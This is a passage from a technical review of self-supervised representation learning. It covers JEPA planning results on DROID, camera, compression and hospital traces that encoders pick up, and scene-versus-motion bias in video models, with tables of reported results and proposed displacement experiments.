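*H-JEPA* reports a grid of DROID runs in which models planned well only when trained with both SIGReg and inverse dynamics. Without SIGReg, the models collapsed at every weight on the inverse-dynamics loss, including 200. Their representations effectively used between 1 and 14 of 384 dimensions, and their plans were worse than leaving the arm still. With SIGReg but no inverse dynamics, the representation stayed varied, but the plans were barely better than not moving.

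This conflicts with Ivashkov and colleagues' finding that inverse dynamics is enough by itself. One possible reason is scene diversity, since each of their simulated tasks has a fixed scene. The grid had only one training run per setting, and *H-JEPA* cut short five of the runs without SIGReg because they had already collapsed.

The remedy also needs tuning. In a second grid with three runs per setting, a large weight on inverse dynamics with a small one on SIGReg barely beat an arm that stays still, and the opposite combination did worse. Settings across a broad band worked well when the two weights rose together. Changing the objective was therefore necessary on DROID, but not sufficient without a search over the weights.

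### How much a remedy has to know

Each of these methods assumes a general rule about which features are useful, rather than listing them. Using negatives from the same video assumes that useful features change, and inverse dynamics assumes that the agent controls them. *MotionJEPA* makes the weakest assumption, that the representation should include changes in the picture as well as whatever is static. These assumptions fail in different cases, which may be why adding inverse dynamics to *MotionJEPA* raised its average success from 81.8% to 86.4%.

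Standard inverse dynamics drops most of what the agent can't control. *CF-JEPA* (2026) tries to keep this information by using the action loss to divide the representation into a controllable part and an uncontrollable part. The paper claims better robustness than standard inverse dynamics. In principle, a planner could then use the uncontrollable part to account for things such as a cyclist, but learning the division still requires data on the agent's actions.

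Other proposals build in more specific knowledge. Gulati and Nemenman mention three as related attempts to repair JEPAs. Yu and colleagues (2025) add auxiliary tasks, so someone has to choose a quantity for the model to predict. Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-JEPA*, intervene on the representations of whole objects, which requires a way to divide the scene into objects. Toso and colleagues (2026) train visual representations to be invariant, so someone must decide which differences between images to ignore. The more precisely such a choice fits the intended task, the less we can learn from the result about unlabelled training in general.

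An experiment using natural video in which the scene differs between recordings could settle much of the dispute about causes. Before training, its designers would list the features to probe, which should include a static feature that matters, a moving object that the agent can't control, something the agent does control, and irrelevant motion such as rain. They would choose the settings without looking at the probe results and repeat the training at several widths.

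If one method kept every useful feature on the list under those conditions, the bias would come from particular losses, and a better loss could remove it. Among the studies here, *H-JEPA*'s runs on DROID come closest to this result. They use real scenes, but the model that kept the arm needed action labels and jointly tuned weights, and its planning score was only about 31%, against 100% for the expert's path. To show that the older regularisers have a fundamental limit, a search would have to cover many more than ten weights, also vary the time step, the width and the length of training, and fail in every setting.

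Even such a success would depend on the list. In the games, six to eight numbers describe the whole world, so a representation of 192 numbers can hold everything and nobody has to choose what to leave out. A method for street video has to leave out most of the scene, and it can't learn from unlabelled frames alone whether a user will later ask about the cyclist or the clouds.

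## Shortcuts found in trained image encoders

Researchers added the nuisances to the dot videos, collages and games, but ordinary photographs already contain some. Doersch, Gupta and Efros came across one in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (2015) while training a network to predict where one patch of a photograph lies relative to another. The task should encourage the network to recognise objects, because an ear is easier to place relative to an eye if the network recognises both. But a lens bends different colours by slightly different amounts. This effect, called chromatic aberration, leaves faint colour fringes that change with distance from the centre of the picture, so the network can place a patch using the fringes alone.

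They noticed the problem when they searched for similar patches and found that some matches came from the same position in other photographs, regardless of their content. They then trained a network to predict a patch's absolute coordinates. On the 10% of photographs where it did best, its root-mean-square error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. A colour transformation they call projection raised the error to 0.321, so it removed much of the cue. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) instead blurred an image's colours and left its brightness sharp.

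So a patch's position was readable, and some of the search results relied on it. Neither test shows that the fringes displaced information about objects. Most research on trained encoders doesn't show displacement either, because doing so usually requires retraining, which is expensive for a large model.

### Camera and processing traces

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for traces of image processing and acquisition in 47 pretrained encoders from three families (*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*). Eleven are supervised encoders trained on ImageNet's class labels. Twenty-four are image-text encoders, such as CLIP, trained to match photographs with their captions. The other twelve are self-supervised encoders trained with the joint-embedding methods DINO, DINOv2 and MoCo v3.

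Some of the traces come from JPEG compression, sharpening, resizing, and the interpolation method used for resizing. Ramos and colleagues processed each training photograph with a randomly chosen setting, so the setting was unrelated to the photograph's subject. They then trained a linear probe to predict the setting from the frozen representations. On ImageNet, the probe was more than 80% accurate with some image-text encoders for JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing, compared with 17%, 33% and 33% for guessing. Accuracy was nearly as high with several supervised encoders, mostly those with a convolutional design called ConvNeXt. It was generally lowest with the self-supervised encoders for every kind of processing.

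Other traces come from the camera's make and model, exposure, aperture and focal length. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr, along with the camera settings stored in the image files. A photograph's subject can be a clue to the camera used, since people photograph birds with long lenses. The researchers therefore masked the central 95% of each image, which leaves too little to recognise objects, and kept each photographer's work entirely in either the training data or the test data.

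Random guessing among nine camera makers gives 11% accuracy. The probe exceeded 20% with every image-text encoder and 30% with some of them. Not every supervised encoder reached 20%, and no self-supervised encoder exceeded 30%. The gaps between families were narrower for camera traces than for processing, and a self-supervised encoder scored highest for some camera settings. The probe can therefore read camera traces from all three families.

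A readable trace may still have little effect on which images an encoder treats as similar. Ramos and colleagues counted how many of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera, smartphone or not:

| Encoder | Family | Neighbours from the same type of camera |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Image-text | 70.0% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Image-text | 59.0% |
| MoCo v3 ViT-B | Self-supervised | 58.3% |
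| ConvNeXt-B | Supervised | 57.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | Self-supervised | 54.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | Supervised | 53.1% |

If both types are equally common, an encoder insensitive to the camera would score about 50%. Part of the score above 50% may come from subject matter, because these photographs were not masked and people photograph different things with phones. MoCo v3 also scored higher than both supervised encoders, so self-supervised encoders aren't always less sensitive to the camera.

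Ramos and colleagues tested whether encoders rely on processing traces by classifying each photograph from the classes of its nearest neighbours. In one arrangement, the photograph had the same JPEG setting as all the training images of its own class, and images of all other classes had a different one. In the opposite arrangement, it shared its setting with all the other classes but not its own. The photographs' subjects were the same in both, so any difference in accuracy comes from the trace. JPEG compression had the largest effect and interpolation almost none. Image-text encoders were the most sensitive, followed by some supervised encoders, and self-supervised encoders were the least sensitive.

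Accuracy was only slightly lower with random settings than with uniform settings, so the traces do serious harm only when they correlate with what the user wants to predict.

Camera type can also mislead a search for a particular object. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone from 2018 or later and once with a digital camera from 2014 or earlier. Given one photograph from a pair, each encoder had to find the other. Every encoder did worse when the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the query. At least one fell from a nearly perfect score to below 85%. Scores again fell most for the image-text encoders.

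### Why encoders keep the traces

A follow-up paper, *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026), proposes that encoders learn these traces because they correlate with content. For example, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. An encoder that learns from labels or captions can use the trace as a clue to the subject.

They tested this by recompressing every ImageNet training photograph with one of 22 JPEG settings. They assigned each class one setting, and each photograph received its class's setting with probability $p$ and a random one otherwise. They then trained supervised networks from scratch. At $p = 0$, a probe could barely predict the JPEG setting. As $p$ rose, the probe got better at predicting the setting, and also at predicting resizing, aperture and the camera's maker, which the experiment had not linked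 to the classes.

Strong correlations also lowered accuracy on the original test photographs but raised it on test photographs recompressed by the same rule as the training set. This is clear evidence that the networks relied on compression traces, but only weak evidence that the traces displaced information about the objects, since a network that follows a misleading trace will make mistakes even if it still encodes the object. In a two-class example, a linear correction applied after training separated the classes better even for the network trained at $p = 1$, so that network still encoded some information about the objects.

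Probes could already predict the JPEG setting after two of the network's five blocks, whichever training data Stojnić and colleagues used. In the network trained with strong correlations, the setting kept getting easier to predict in the deeper blocks. In the network trained on ordinary ImageNet it became harder, so an ordinary supervised network partly discards the JPEG information it picks up early.

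Stojnić and colleagues built three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs for image-text training. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between a caption's topic and the camera settings was 0.166 in one set, 0.255 (the natural level) in another and 0.396 in the third. The strongest association consistently made the encoders more sensitive to camera type, and the weakest tended to make them less sensitive. The effect on how well a probe could read the settings was less clear.

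The correlation between JPEG setting and class may not be the whole explanation. At $p = 0$, random recompression removes this correlation, but it also shows the network every class at every setting, which works like an augmentation. Stojnić and colleagues also trained networks on pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, all with the same JPEG setting. Probes on these networks still identified JPEG settings with 29.9% accuracy and resizing with 61.6%, about as well as after training on real photographs. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the generator reproduces traces from its own training data. Alternatively, networks may stay sensitive to such traces unless training varies them.

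Varying them helps. The next table shows two remedies for a supervised network. The first adds DINOv2's augmentations, which randomly change colours, blur the image and turn it grey. The second adds a corrective linear layer, trained afterwards to hide the JPEG setting. The last three columns give the percentage-point change in accuracy between helpful and misleading traces.

| Training | JPEG setting read | Resizing read | Class accuracy | JPEG effect | Resizing effect | Camera effect |
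|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3% | 63.4% | 78.2% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| With augmentations | 30.7% | 53.1% | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| With corrective layer | 31.2% | 56.1% | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| With both | 24.7% | 46.9% | 76.5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

With both remedies, a probe still identifies the resizing with accuracy well above the 33% expected from guessing, yet resizing changes class accuracy by only 0.7 points, so a detectable trace can be nearly harmless. Class accuracy also fell slightly as the traces faded, which gives no sign that they had been displacing useful content. The augmentations raised accuracy on altered test sets, such as from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. That could reflect less reliance on traces, but any network that depends less on colour would also tend to do better on sketches.

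None of this retraining used a self-supervised loss. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that self-supervised encoders are less sensitive to these traces because they don't learn from labels or captions, but still somewhat sensitive because the traces help to match views of the same photograph. Two crops of one file share its camera and compression history, just as two frames of a dot video share a fixed background. Self-supervised encoders generally carry weaker traces than image-text ones in these tests, which suggests that agreement between views is not enough to make an encoder favour such signals.

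Augmentation is the most likely reason. When Ramos and colleagues retrained a CLIP model with DINOv2's colour and blur augmentations, processing traces became much harder to read and affected classification much less. The effect on camera traces was smaller and less consistent. This agrees with the linear theory of low-variance features, in which a faint shared feature loses its advantage when augmentations disturb it. Augmentation can't be the only reason, because SigLIP encodes JPEG settings relatively weakly despite being trained without heavy augmentation.

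The twelve self-supervised encoders also include no JEPA or masked autoencoder. The good results for DINO may not carry over to a method that only hides parts of a photograph, because every part still has the same trace.

### What makes two images similar

The camera experiments began with a list of suspected traces. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) instead asked which pixels make an encoder treat two images as similar. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its questioner.

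Their method, BiLRP, starts from the dot product of two representations:

$$y = \sum_k f_k(x)\,f_k(x')$$

It works backwards through the network and divides each output $f_k$ among the patches of the image. If patch $i$ of the first image contributes $r_{ik}$ to output $k$, and patch $j$ of the second contributes $r'_{jk}$, then the pair of patches contributes

$$R_{ij} = \sum_k r_{ik}\,r'_{jk}$$

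to the similarity. A large value links two regions that together make the images look alike to the encoder. This can reveal an unexpected cue, but it is only an attribution, so Kauffmann and colleagues also checked whether accuracy fell when the cue stopped being informative.

A classifier using the output of PubMedCLIP, a medical image-text encoder, detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with 88.6% balanced accuracy across two collections, only one of which contained positive cases. Within that collection, balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and the classifier misclassified 40% of the negative cases as positive. BiLRP traced the similarity between positive X-rays to written annotations on the images.

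The next comparison covered four encoders with the same ResNet50 architecture. Barlow Twins is a self-supervised method similar to SimCLR, but it prevents collapse differently. One task was to distinguish eight kinds of truck, and the other was to distinguish sixteen kinds of fish. In the changed conditions, the same logo was added to every truck picture, and the fish pictures all contained people, with the classes rebalanced.

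| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (image-text) | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR (self-supervised) | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins (self-supervised) | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Supervised | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

CLIP relied on text: much of the similarity it found between two pictures of garbage trucks came from a logo in the corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins responded to the truck itself. When Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that respond most to text, CLIP's accuracy on pictures with the logo rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, and its accuracy on the original pictures did not fall.

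On the fish pictures, all three encoders trained without class labels responded to the people and hardly at all to the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this to random cropping in SimCLR and Barlow Twins. A person in the middle of a picture appears in most crops, so these encoders can match the crops using the person alone. If so, this is the same mechanism by which added digits displaced other content in controlled experiments. But they didn't test their explanation by retraining the encoders with different crops.

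The accuracy figures also limit how much information about the fish could have been displaced. Barlow Twins still allowed 75.6% accuracy in the harder condition, compared with about 6% for guessing among sixteen classes. Information about the fish was therefore still readable, even though it contributed little to similarity. This bias would affect a user who searches for similar images more than one who trains a linear classifier.

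Kauffmann and colleagues also found that some systems for detecting manufacturing defects rely on how images are processed. They tested PatchCore, which uses features from a pretrained network, and its F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.85 when they switched to a better resizing method. The F1 score combines missed defects and false alarms. After the same switch, a simpler detector that compares pixels directly missed 26% of defects instead of 4%, because it had relied on fine-grained noise that the better method smooths away.

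### Hospital signatures in pathology encoders

The strongest evidence that self-supervised encoders pick up nuisance signals comes from medicine. Pathology encoders learn from microscope images of stained tissue. Hospitals cut, stain and scan tissue differently, and these differences persist across all the images from one slide. Unlike a JPEG trace, they can change the colour of the entire image.

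de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such encoders on 2,000 small image patches covering five types of cancer and five hospitals. Logistic regression on the frozen representations identified the hospital with 93.2% to 99.3% accuracy and the type of cancer with 68.9% to 83.0%. The hospital was easier to read in every encoder. Part of this gap may come from patches that contain too little tissue to identify the cancer.

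They also measured whether cancer type or hospital has more influence on the distances between representations. Their robustness index uses the 50 nearest neighbours of every patch. It divides the total number of neighbours that share the patch's cancer type by the total number that share its hospital, with both totals taken over the whole dataset.

A value above 1 means that neighbours share a cancer type more often than they share a hospital. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, with 1.2, while Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. Neighbours from the same slide share both properties, which moves the index towards 1.

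The hospital also affected the predictions. De Jong and colleagues examined the neighbours that led a nearest-neighbour classifier to assign patches to the wrong cancer. For the two cancers with data from all five hospitals, a fifth of these neighbours would come from the patch's own hospital by chance. With Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did.

One objection is that an encoder should record real differences between images, and a later classifier can learn to ignore the hospital. De Jong and colleagues reply that patients also differ between hospitals, so the directions that encode the hospital probably overlap with those that encode disease. They also found that logistic regression made more errors on the patches that a nearest-neighbour classifier misclassified because of the hospital. This is weaker evidence, because both classifiers would fail on patches that are hard to classify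 regardless of the hospital.

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, developed a measure that leaves out neighbours sharing both properties. For each sample, it compares the average distance to the five nearest samples with the same biology from other hospitals and to the five nearest with different biology from the same hospital. The margin lies between −1 and 1, and is positive when biology brings samples closer together than the hospital does. They applied it to 20 pathology encoders, with DINOv2-B, trained on ordinary photographs, as a control. The table gives some of their results on lymph-node tissue, where the biological task is to tell tumour from normal tissue:

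| Encoder | Tissue class read | Hospital read | Median margin | Samples with a margin of zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | −0.21 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2-B (control) | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.05 | 34.5% |

Seven of the 20 pathology encoders had a negative median margin, and even the best had many samples for which the hospital dominated. The control shows that an encoder can reveal the hospital without training on pathology images. Eleven of the pathology encoders had a lower median margin than the control, though all 20 were better at identifying the tissue class. CONCH, which learned from captions as well as images, tied for the highest median margin, so image-text encoders aren't always the most sensitive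 to nuisances.

These figures don't rule out displacement, although tumours are almost perfectly readable even from Hibou-L. The probe assigns a sample the majority class of its nearest neighbours, which mostly share both its tissue class and its hospital, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show how well the tumour could be read at a hospital without labelled examples. Grisi and colleagues do link margins to reliance on shortcuts, reporting that encoders with higher median margins lost less accuracy when a shortcut misled a linear classifier.

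Larger training sets seem to improve robustness. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites work by Kömen and colleagues on 20 encoders, in which robustness had a correlation of 0.692 with training set size, but no encoder was fully robust. Standardising the stain colours and then correcting the representations for differences between hospitals did not eliminate the loss of accuracy across hospitals.

More recent proposals retrain the encoders themselves. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tunes ten encoders and evaluates them on a benchmark with 34 medical centres. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) recommends matched acquisitions, which are images of the same tissue under different stains or scanners. When these images are used as positive pairs, each pair shares the biology but not the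 stain or scanner signature.

### Supervised networks as a comparison

Shortcuts are also common in supervised networks. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) found incidental features in ImageNet that can make a classifier predict a class even when the object is absent, such as graffiti for freight cars. The supervised networks in the recompression experiments also learned JPEG settings. Finding a shortcut in a self-supervised encoder therefore doesn't show that self-supervision caused it.

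Supervised and self-supervised training have different weaknesses. A supervised network benefits from using a nuisance signal only if the signal correlates with the labels, so supervision had a clear advantage in the controlled experiments with added digits.

Results on trained encoders are mixed. On the fish pictures with people, the supervised ResNet50 lost 2.0 points, SimCLR lost 3.6 and Barlow Twins lost 7.5. On the trucks with a logo, the self-supervised encoders were at least as stable as the supervised one. One lost 0.3 points and the other lost nothing, while the supervised encoder lost 0.6. The supervised network had an advantage if its training labels included these classes, as they do in standard ImageNet training.

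Self-supervised encoders were less sensitive to camera and processing traces than many supervised ones. But DINOv2's augmentations also made a supervised network less sensitive, so the difference may partly reflect augmentation. A fair test would give both networks the same architecture, photographs and augmentations and change only the loss. It should also report accuracy on the worst combination of class and background, because average accuracy can stay high even when a shortcut fails on one group of images.

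### A retraining test for displacement

The 2022 comparison of fixed and changing backgrounds suggests a way to test for displacement in real photographs. Researchers would train two self-supervised encoders on the same images, recompressed and resized at random. For one encoder, both views of a photograph would share the same compression and resizing settings, and for the other, each view would get its own. Individual images would be equally degraded in both conditions, so the only difference would be how much the traces of this processing help match views. Training a supervised network on the same views would show how much of the effect is specific to self-supervision.

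Three measurements could then separate the possible outcomes. If independent settings only made the trace harder to read, the trace was present but harmless. If they also narrowed the accuracy gap between helpful and misleading traces, the classifier had relied on the trace. If they also improved probes for object class, trained and tested on images with uniform settings, the trace had displaced useful content. The experiment would need to include a JEPA or another method without colour and blur augmentations, because those augmentations already suppress much of the trace.

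In pathology, the same design could use slides scanned on two machines. One encoder would train on pairs of images from a single scanner, and the other on pairs showing the same tissue on both scanners. Testing each encoder on images from hospitals not in the training data would show whether picking up the scanner signature had made the encoder capture less information about disease.

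## Scene and motion in trained video models

Ordinary video rarely supplies training pairs as useful as scans of the same tissue on two machines. Two clips from one recording of a football match show the same pitch and stands, while clips from other recordings show kitchens, beaches or stages, so an encoder can match clips by scenery alone. In *Motion-aware Contrastive Video Representation Learning via Foreground-background Merging*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with two clips from a video of a diver. The background fills more than three-quarters of the picture and is almost identical in both clips, but the diver stands on the springboard in one and takes off in the other. Training the encoder to represent the two clips similarly rewards it for recording the pool and may penalise it for recording the diver's actions.

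Training strongly rewards video models for encoding the scene. Researchers disagree about whether this causes the models to lose information about motion, and whether it still does in the large predictive models that have largely replaced contrastive ones.

### Changing the background within a pair

Much of the early evidence comes from MoCo, a contrastive method that keeps a queue of earlier inputs to use as negatives. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Removing the Background by Adding the Background*, took two differently cropped clips from one video as a positive pair and disturbed one of them. They picked a single frame $x_k$ from that clip and blended it into every frame $x_j$:

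$$\hat x_j = (1-\lambda)\,x_j + \lambda\,x_k$$

The weight $\lambda$ was a random number between 0 and 0.3. The same still frame is added to every frame, so it cancels when one frame is subtracted from the next. The differences between frames are only multiplied by $1-\lambda$, which preserves the pattern of motion.

Wang and colleagues trained a video network called I3D in this way on Kinetics-400, a collection of about 240,000 clips of human actions, without using its labels. They then fine-tuned the whole network on smaller labelled datasets. UCF101 and HMDB51 cover a wide range of human actions, and Diving48 contains 48 kinds of dive. The table gives the accuracy after fine-tuning:

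| Starting point | UCF101 | HMDB51 | Diving48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 60.5% | 21.2% | not given |
| MoCo | 70.4% | 36.3% | 47.9% |
| MoCo with the added frame | 86.8% | 55.4% | 62.4% |
| Supervised training on Kinetics-400 | 96.8% | 74.5% | 27.4% |

The gains are large, but the Diving48 results are hard to interpret. In Ding and colleagues' later comparison, which used corrected labels for that dataset, a network with random starting weights reached 57.4%. That is above the earlier paper's 47.9% for MoCo and more than twice its supervised figure. The later comparison also lists 62.4% for the added-frame method, only five points above no pretraining. The two papers probably differ in labels or fine-tuning, and the true gain on Diving48 is unknown without a score for MoCo without added frames under the newer conditions.

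The formula also casts doubt on the explanation in the paper's title. If the camera stands still, a background pixel has the same value $b$ in every frame, and $(1-\lambda)b + \lambda b = b$. Blending therefore changes the background only when the camera moves. With a fixed camera, it just adds a faint, motionless copy of the person. Wang and colleagues argue that an encoder trained to ignore the added frame must also ignore the background, because the two have similar pixel statistics. But when the camera is fixed, the encoder is at least as likely to learn to ignore the person's still outline.

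Ding and colleagues changed the background. To find the moving object, they added up the differences between successive frames, which picks out its edges, and then used colour to fill in the rest. (*MotionJEPA* later used such difference images as a training target.) They kept the half of the picture most likely to be foreground and pasted it onto a clip from another video, so the two clips in a positive pair shared the moving object but not the background. The new background also contains movement, which Ding and colleagues consider necessary because the encoder could otherwise solve the task by detecting which region moves.

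Both groups also tried several sources for the added material. All the networks in the next table are I3D models trained with MoCo on UCF101:

| Study | Change to one clip of the pair | UCF101 | HMDB51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | None | 72.7% | 42.1% |
| | Random noise, the same in every frame | 73.2% | 42.4% |
| | Another moving video blended in | 68.3% | 38.1% |
| | Still frame from another video blended in | 77.4% | 46.5% |
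| | Still frame from the same video blended in | 82.4% | 52.9% |
| Ding and colleagues | None | 75.8% | 45.5% |
| | Background from another moment of the same video | 77.4% | 47.6% |
| | Background from another video | 81.2% | 52.6% |

The two studies' methods affect the person differently, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether the new material should come from the same video or a different one. A blended frame covers the whole picture, so a frame from another video also obscures the person. Cutting and pasting leaves the person intact, and a background from the same video is nearly identical to the one it replaces.

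Ding and colleagues' last two rows are the clearest evidence here about scenery. Both conditions use the same cutting and pasting and differ mainly in whether the pair still shares a background. Removing the shared background added 3.8 points on UCF101 and 5.0 on HMDB51. The method depends on finding the moving object, which Ding and colleagues say becomes unreliable when the camera moves or when the object and background have similar colours. But even a crude mask, which kept a fixed blob in the middle of the picture on the assumption that people film what interests them, raised UCF101 accuracy to 77.9%.

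### What the gains say about motion

Neither remedy lowered accuracy on UCF101 or HMDB51, although scenery is a strong clue to the action in both, as a pitch is to football. Fine-tuning may explain this, since it lets the network relearn any scenery that helps. The scores therefore measure how good the pretrained weights are as a starting point, which is a less direct test of what the representation contains than a probe on a frozen encoder.

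High accuracy on UCF101 does not require much motion. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier network that reached 85% after training on only three frames per video. Their own best result with I3D was 86.8%. The networks differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but a score in this range can't show that a model has learned how people move.

Wang and colleagues trained a network on motionless videos, made by repeating one frame, and measured how well it recognised each HMDB51 class. The classes it recognised worst tended to gain most from the added-frame method, with a correlation of −0.48, as expected if the method improved motion features. But part of the correlation may be a ceiling effect, because they measured gains relative to the MoCo score, and classes that are easy to recognise from one frame probably had high MoCo scores already, with less room to improve.

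They also made a version of HMDB51 cropped to the people in each frame, which removes most of the scenery. The figures for MoCo are worked out from the gains that they report:

| Pretraining | HMDB51 | Cropped to people | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised on Kinetics-400 | 74.5% | 43.5% | 42% |
| MoCo | about 37% | about 25% | 34% |
| MoCo with the added frame | 55.4% | 40.6% | 27% |

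The added-frame method led plain MoCo by 18.2 points before cropping and 16.1 points after. If plain MoCo had learned good features of people and merely relied on scenery when it was available, removing the scenery should have closed much of the gap. The result is more consistent with plain MoCo having learned weaker features of people, which would be displacement, though the cropped frames still show posture as well as movement.

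The supervised network lost the most, both in points and as a proportion. Cropping also removes useful objects, such as a horse or a ball, so not all of that loss reflects reliance on irrelevant scenery. Still, the result contradicts the idea that only training without labels produces a preference for scenes.

There is some evidence in the other direction. Ding and colleagues compared the weights that the R(2+1)D network uses to combine information across frames. The weights clustered more tightly after contrastive training than after supervised training. When contrastive training included background replacement, they were spread almost as widely as the supervised weights. Ding and colleagues take the tight clustering as a sign that the contrastive network makes less use of time. This evidence is indirect, because the spread of the weights doesn't determine what the network computes with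 them.

### Sensitivity to frame order and to appearance

A network's accuracy depends on both what it encodes and what information helps on the test. In *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022) tried to measure the encoding directly. They call information static if one frame is enough to reveal it and dynamic if it takes several, so a flashing light is dynamic even though it doesn't move.

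Their measure uses pairs of altered videos. A static pair has the same visual style and the same frames, but in a different order. A dynamic pair has the same movements but two different visual styles, which change its colours and textures. For each kind of pair, they computed how strongly the output of each channel of the network correlates between the two members. If $S_{\text{static}}$ and $S_{\text{dynamic}}$ are the average correlations, the static share of a layer is

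$$\frac{e^{S_{\text{static}}}}{e^{S_{\text{static}}} + e^{S_{\text{dynamic}}} + e^{1}}$$

and the dynamic share has $e^{S_{\text{dynamic}}}$ on top. The last term stands for a pair of identical videos, whose correlation is 1.

The resulting percentages are easy to misread. A network that responded to style alone, with a static correlation of 1 and a dynamic correlation of 0, would still have a dynamic share of 15.5%. It is clearer to turn the shares back into correlations. The table does so for two networks in the extended version of the study, *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (2022). SlowOnly receives eight widely spaced frames, and FastOnly receives 32 frames closer together. Something-Something v2 is a dataset of simple actions with everyday objects:

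| Network | Training data | Static share | Dynamic share | Correlation after shuffling | Correlation after restyling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowOnly | Kinetics-400 | 38.4% | 21.4% | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| SlowOnly | Something-Something v2 | 32.6% | 23.6% | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| FastOnly | Kinetics-400 | 30.9% | 27.3% | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| FastOnly | Something-Something v2 | 23.0% | 28.5% | 0.25 | 0.47 |

Shuffling the frames barely changed the output of the SlowOnly network trained on Kinetics-400, while changing the colours and textures altered it greatly. Training on Something-Something v2 made both networks far more sensitive to frame order but no less sensitive to appearance, so their higher dynamic shares come entirely from the fall in the static correlation. The finding about appearance depends on the version of the study. The earlier paper reports a dynamic share of 28.2% for SlowOnly on Something-Something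 v2, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.62 after restyling.

Kowal and colleagues found that most of the networks they examined, all trained with labels, were biased toward static information. Several networks that process space and time together had about as large a share of dynamic information as one built on two-dimensional image filters. The study helps in judging self-supervised models because it shows how much the results depend on training data and frame rate, even when the type of objective stays the same, but it doesn't measure the effect of training without labels.

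### Tests that reward scenery

Kowal and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled frames, which leaves only static information to learn from, and compared their accuracy with that of normally trained networks. Accuracy fell most on Something-Something v2. Its 174 classes include pairs such as moving an object from left to right and from right to left, which can look alike in a single frame. Networks trained on shuffled Diving48 or Kinetics-400 kept much more of their accuracy.

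The Diving48 result is surprising because the dataset was designed to test motion, and its classes differ by as little as one rotation. The result makes gains on Diving48 weaker evidence of motion learning than is assumed in both remedy papers. Ding and colleagues also fine-tuned their network on Something-Something v2, where it reached 53.3%, but they don't report a score for plain contrastive training, so the improvement on this better test is unknown.

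*SemanticMoments* (2026) gives examples of labels that a model can predict from an object in the picture, without using motion, such as "playing cello" from a cello and "shaving beard" from a razor. A model that ignores motion can therefore score well on a test with such labels, and a better representation of bowing may barely raise the score, because the cello already indicates the answer. *Self-Supervised Video Representation Learning in a Heuristic Decoupled Perspective* (2024) also questions whether accuracy on the usual datasets reflects the quality of the representation. It adds that models can also be biased towards motion. A model that recorded only how a hand moves could not distinguish someone stirring soup from someone stirring paint.

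The most useful comparisons therefore vary the test as well as the training method. *Uncovering the Hidden Dynamics of Video Self-supervised Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Sarkar, Beirami and Etemad, 2023) compares six self-supervised methods, including contrastive methods, non-contrastive joint-embedding methods and a masked autoencoder. It tests changes of context, viewpoint, actor and data source separately. If accuracy falls when the same action takes place somewhere unusual, the model may have relied on the background, but if it falls when the camera moves to the ceiling, the cause could just as well be an unfamiliar view of the person.

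*SEVERE++* (Thoker, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is a broader and newer comparison, with more than 1,100 experiments on eight datasets. It covers ten self-supervised methods that use convolutional networks, seven that train transformers on video alone, and five that train transformers on video with text. Most of the convolutional methods use contrastive losses or tasks such as judging a clip's speed, and the video-only transformers learn by predicting masked content.

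No method was best throughout. The video-only transformers did better on data unlike their training videos, but the convolutional methods were better at telling similar actions apart. The second finding conflicts with the simple view that contrastive training learns scenes and masked prediction learns motion. But several of the contrastive methods were designed to avoid the shortcut. One, TCLR, uses clips from the same video as negatives, and another gives different videos the same artificial motion and treats them as a positive pair. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the training task from that of network design, because the two change together.

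Thoker and colleagues had earlier found that, among convolutional methods, results on the standard benchmarks did not predict how well a method would generalise to other domains, finer distinctions or new tasks. This matters for the remedies because the case for background replacement rests mainly on UCF101 and HMDB51, the standard benchmarks at that time. Both also closely resemble Kinetics-400, since all three consist largely of YouTube videos of one well-framed person.

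### Hiding the same region throughout a clip

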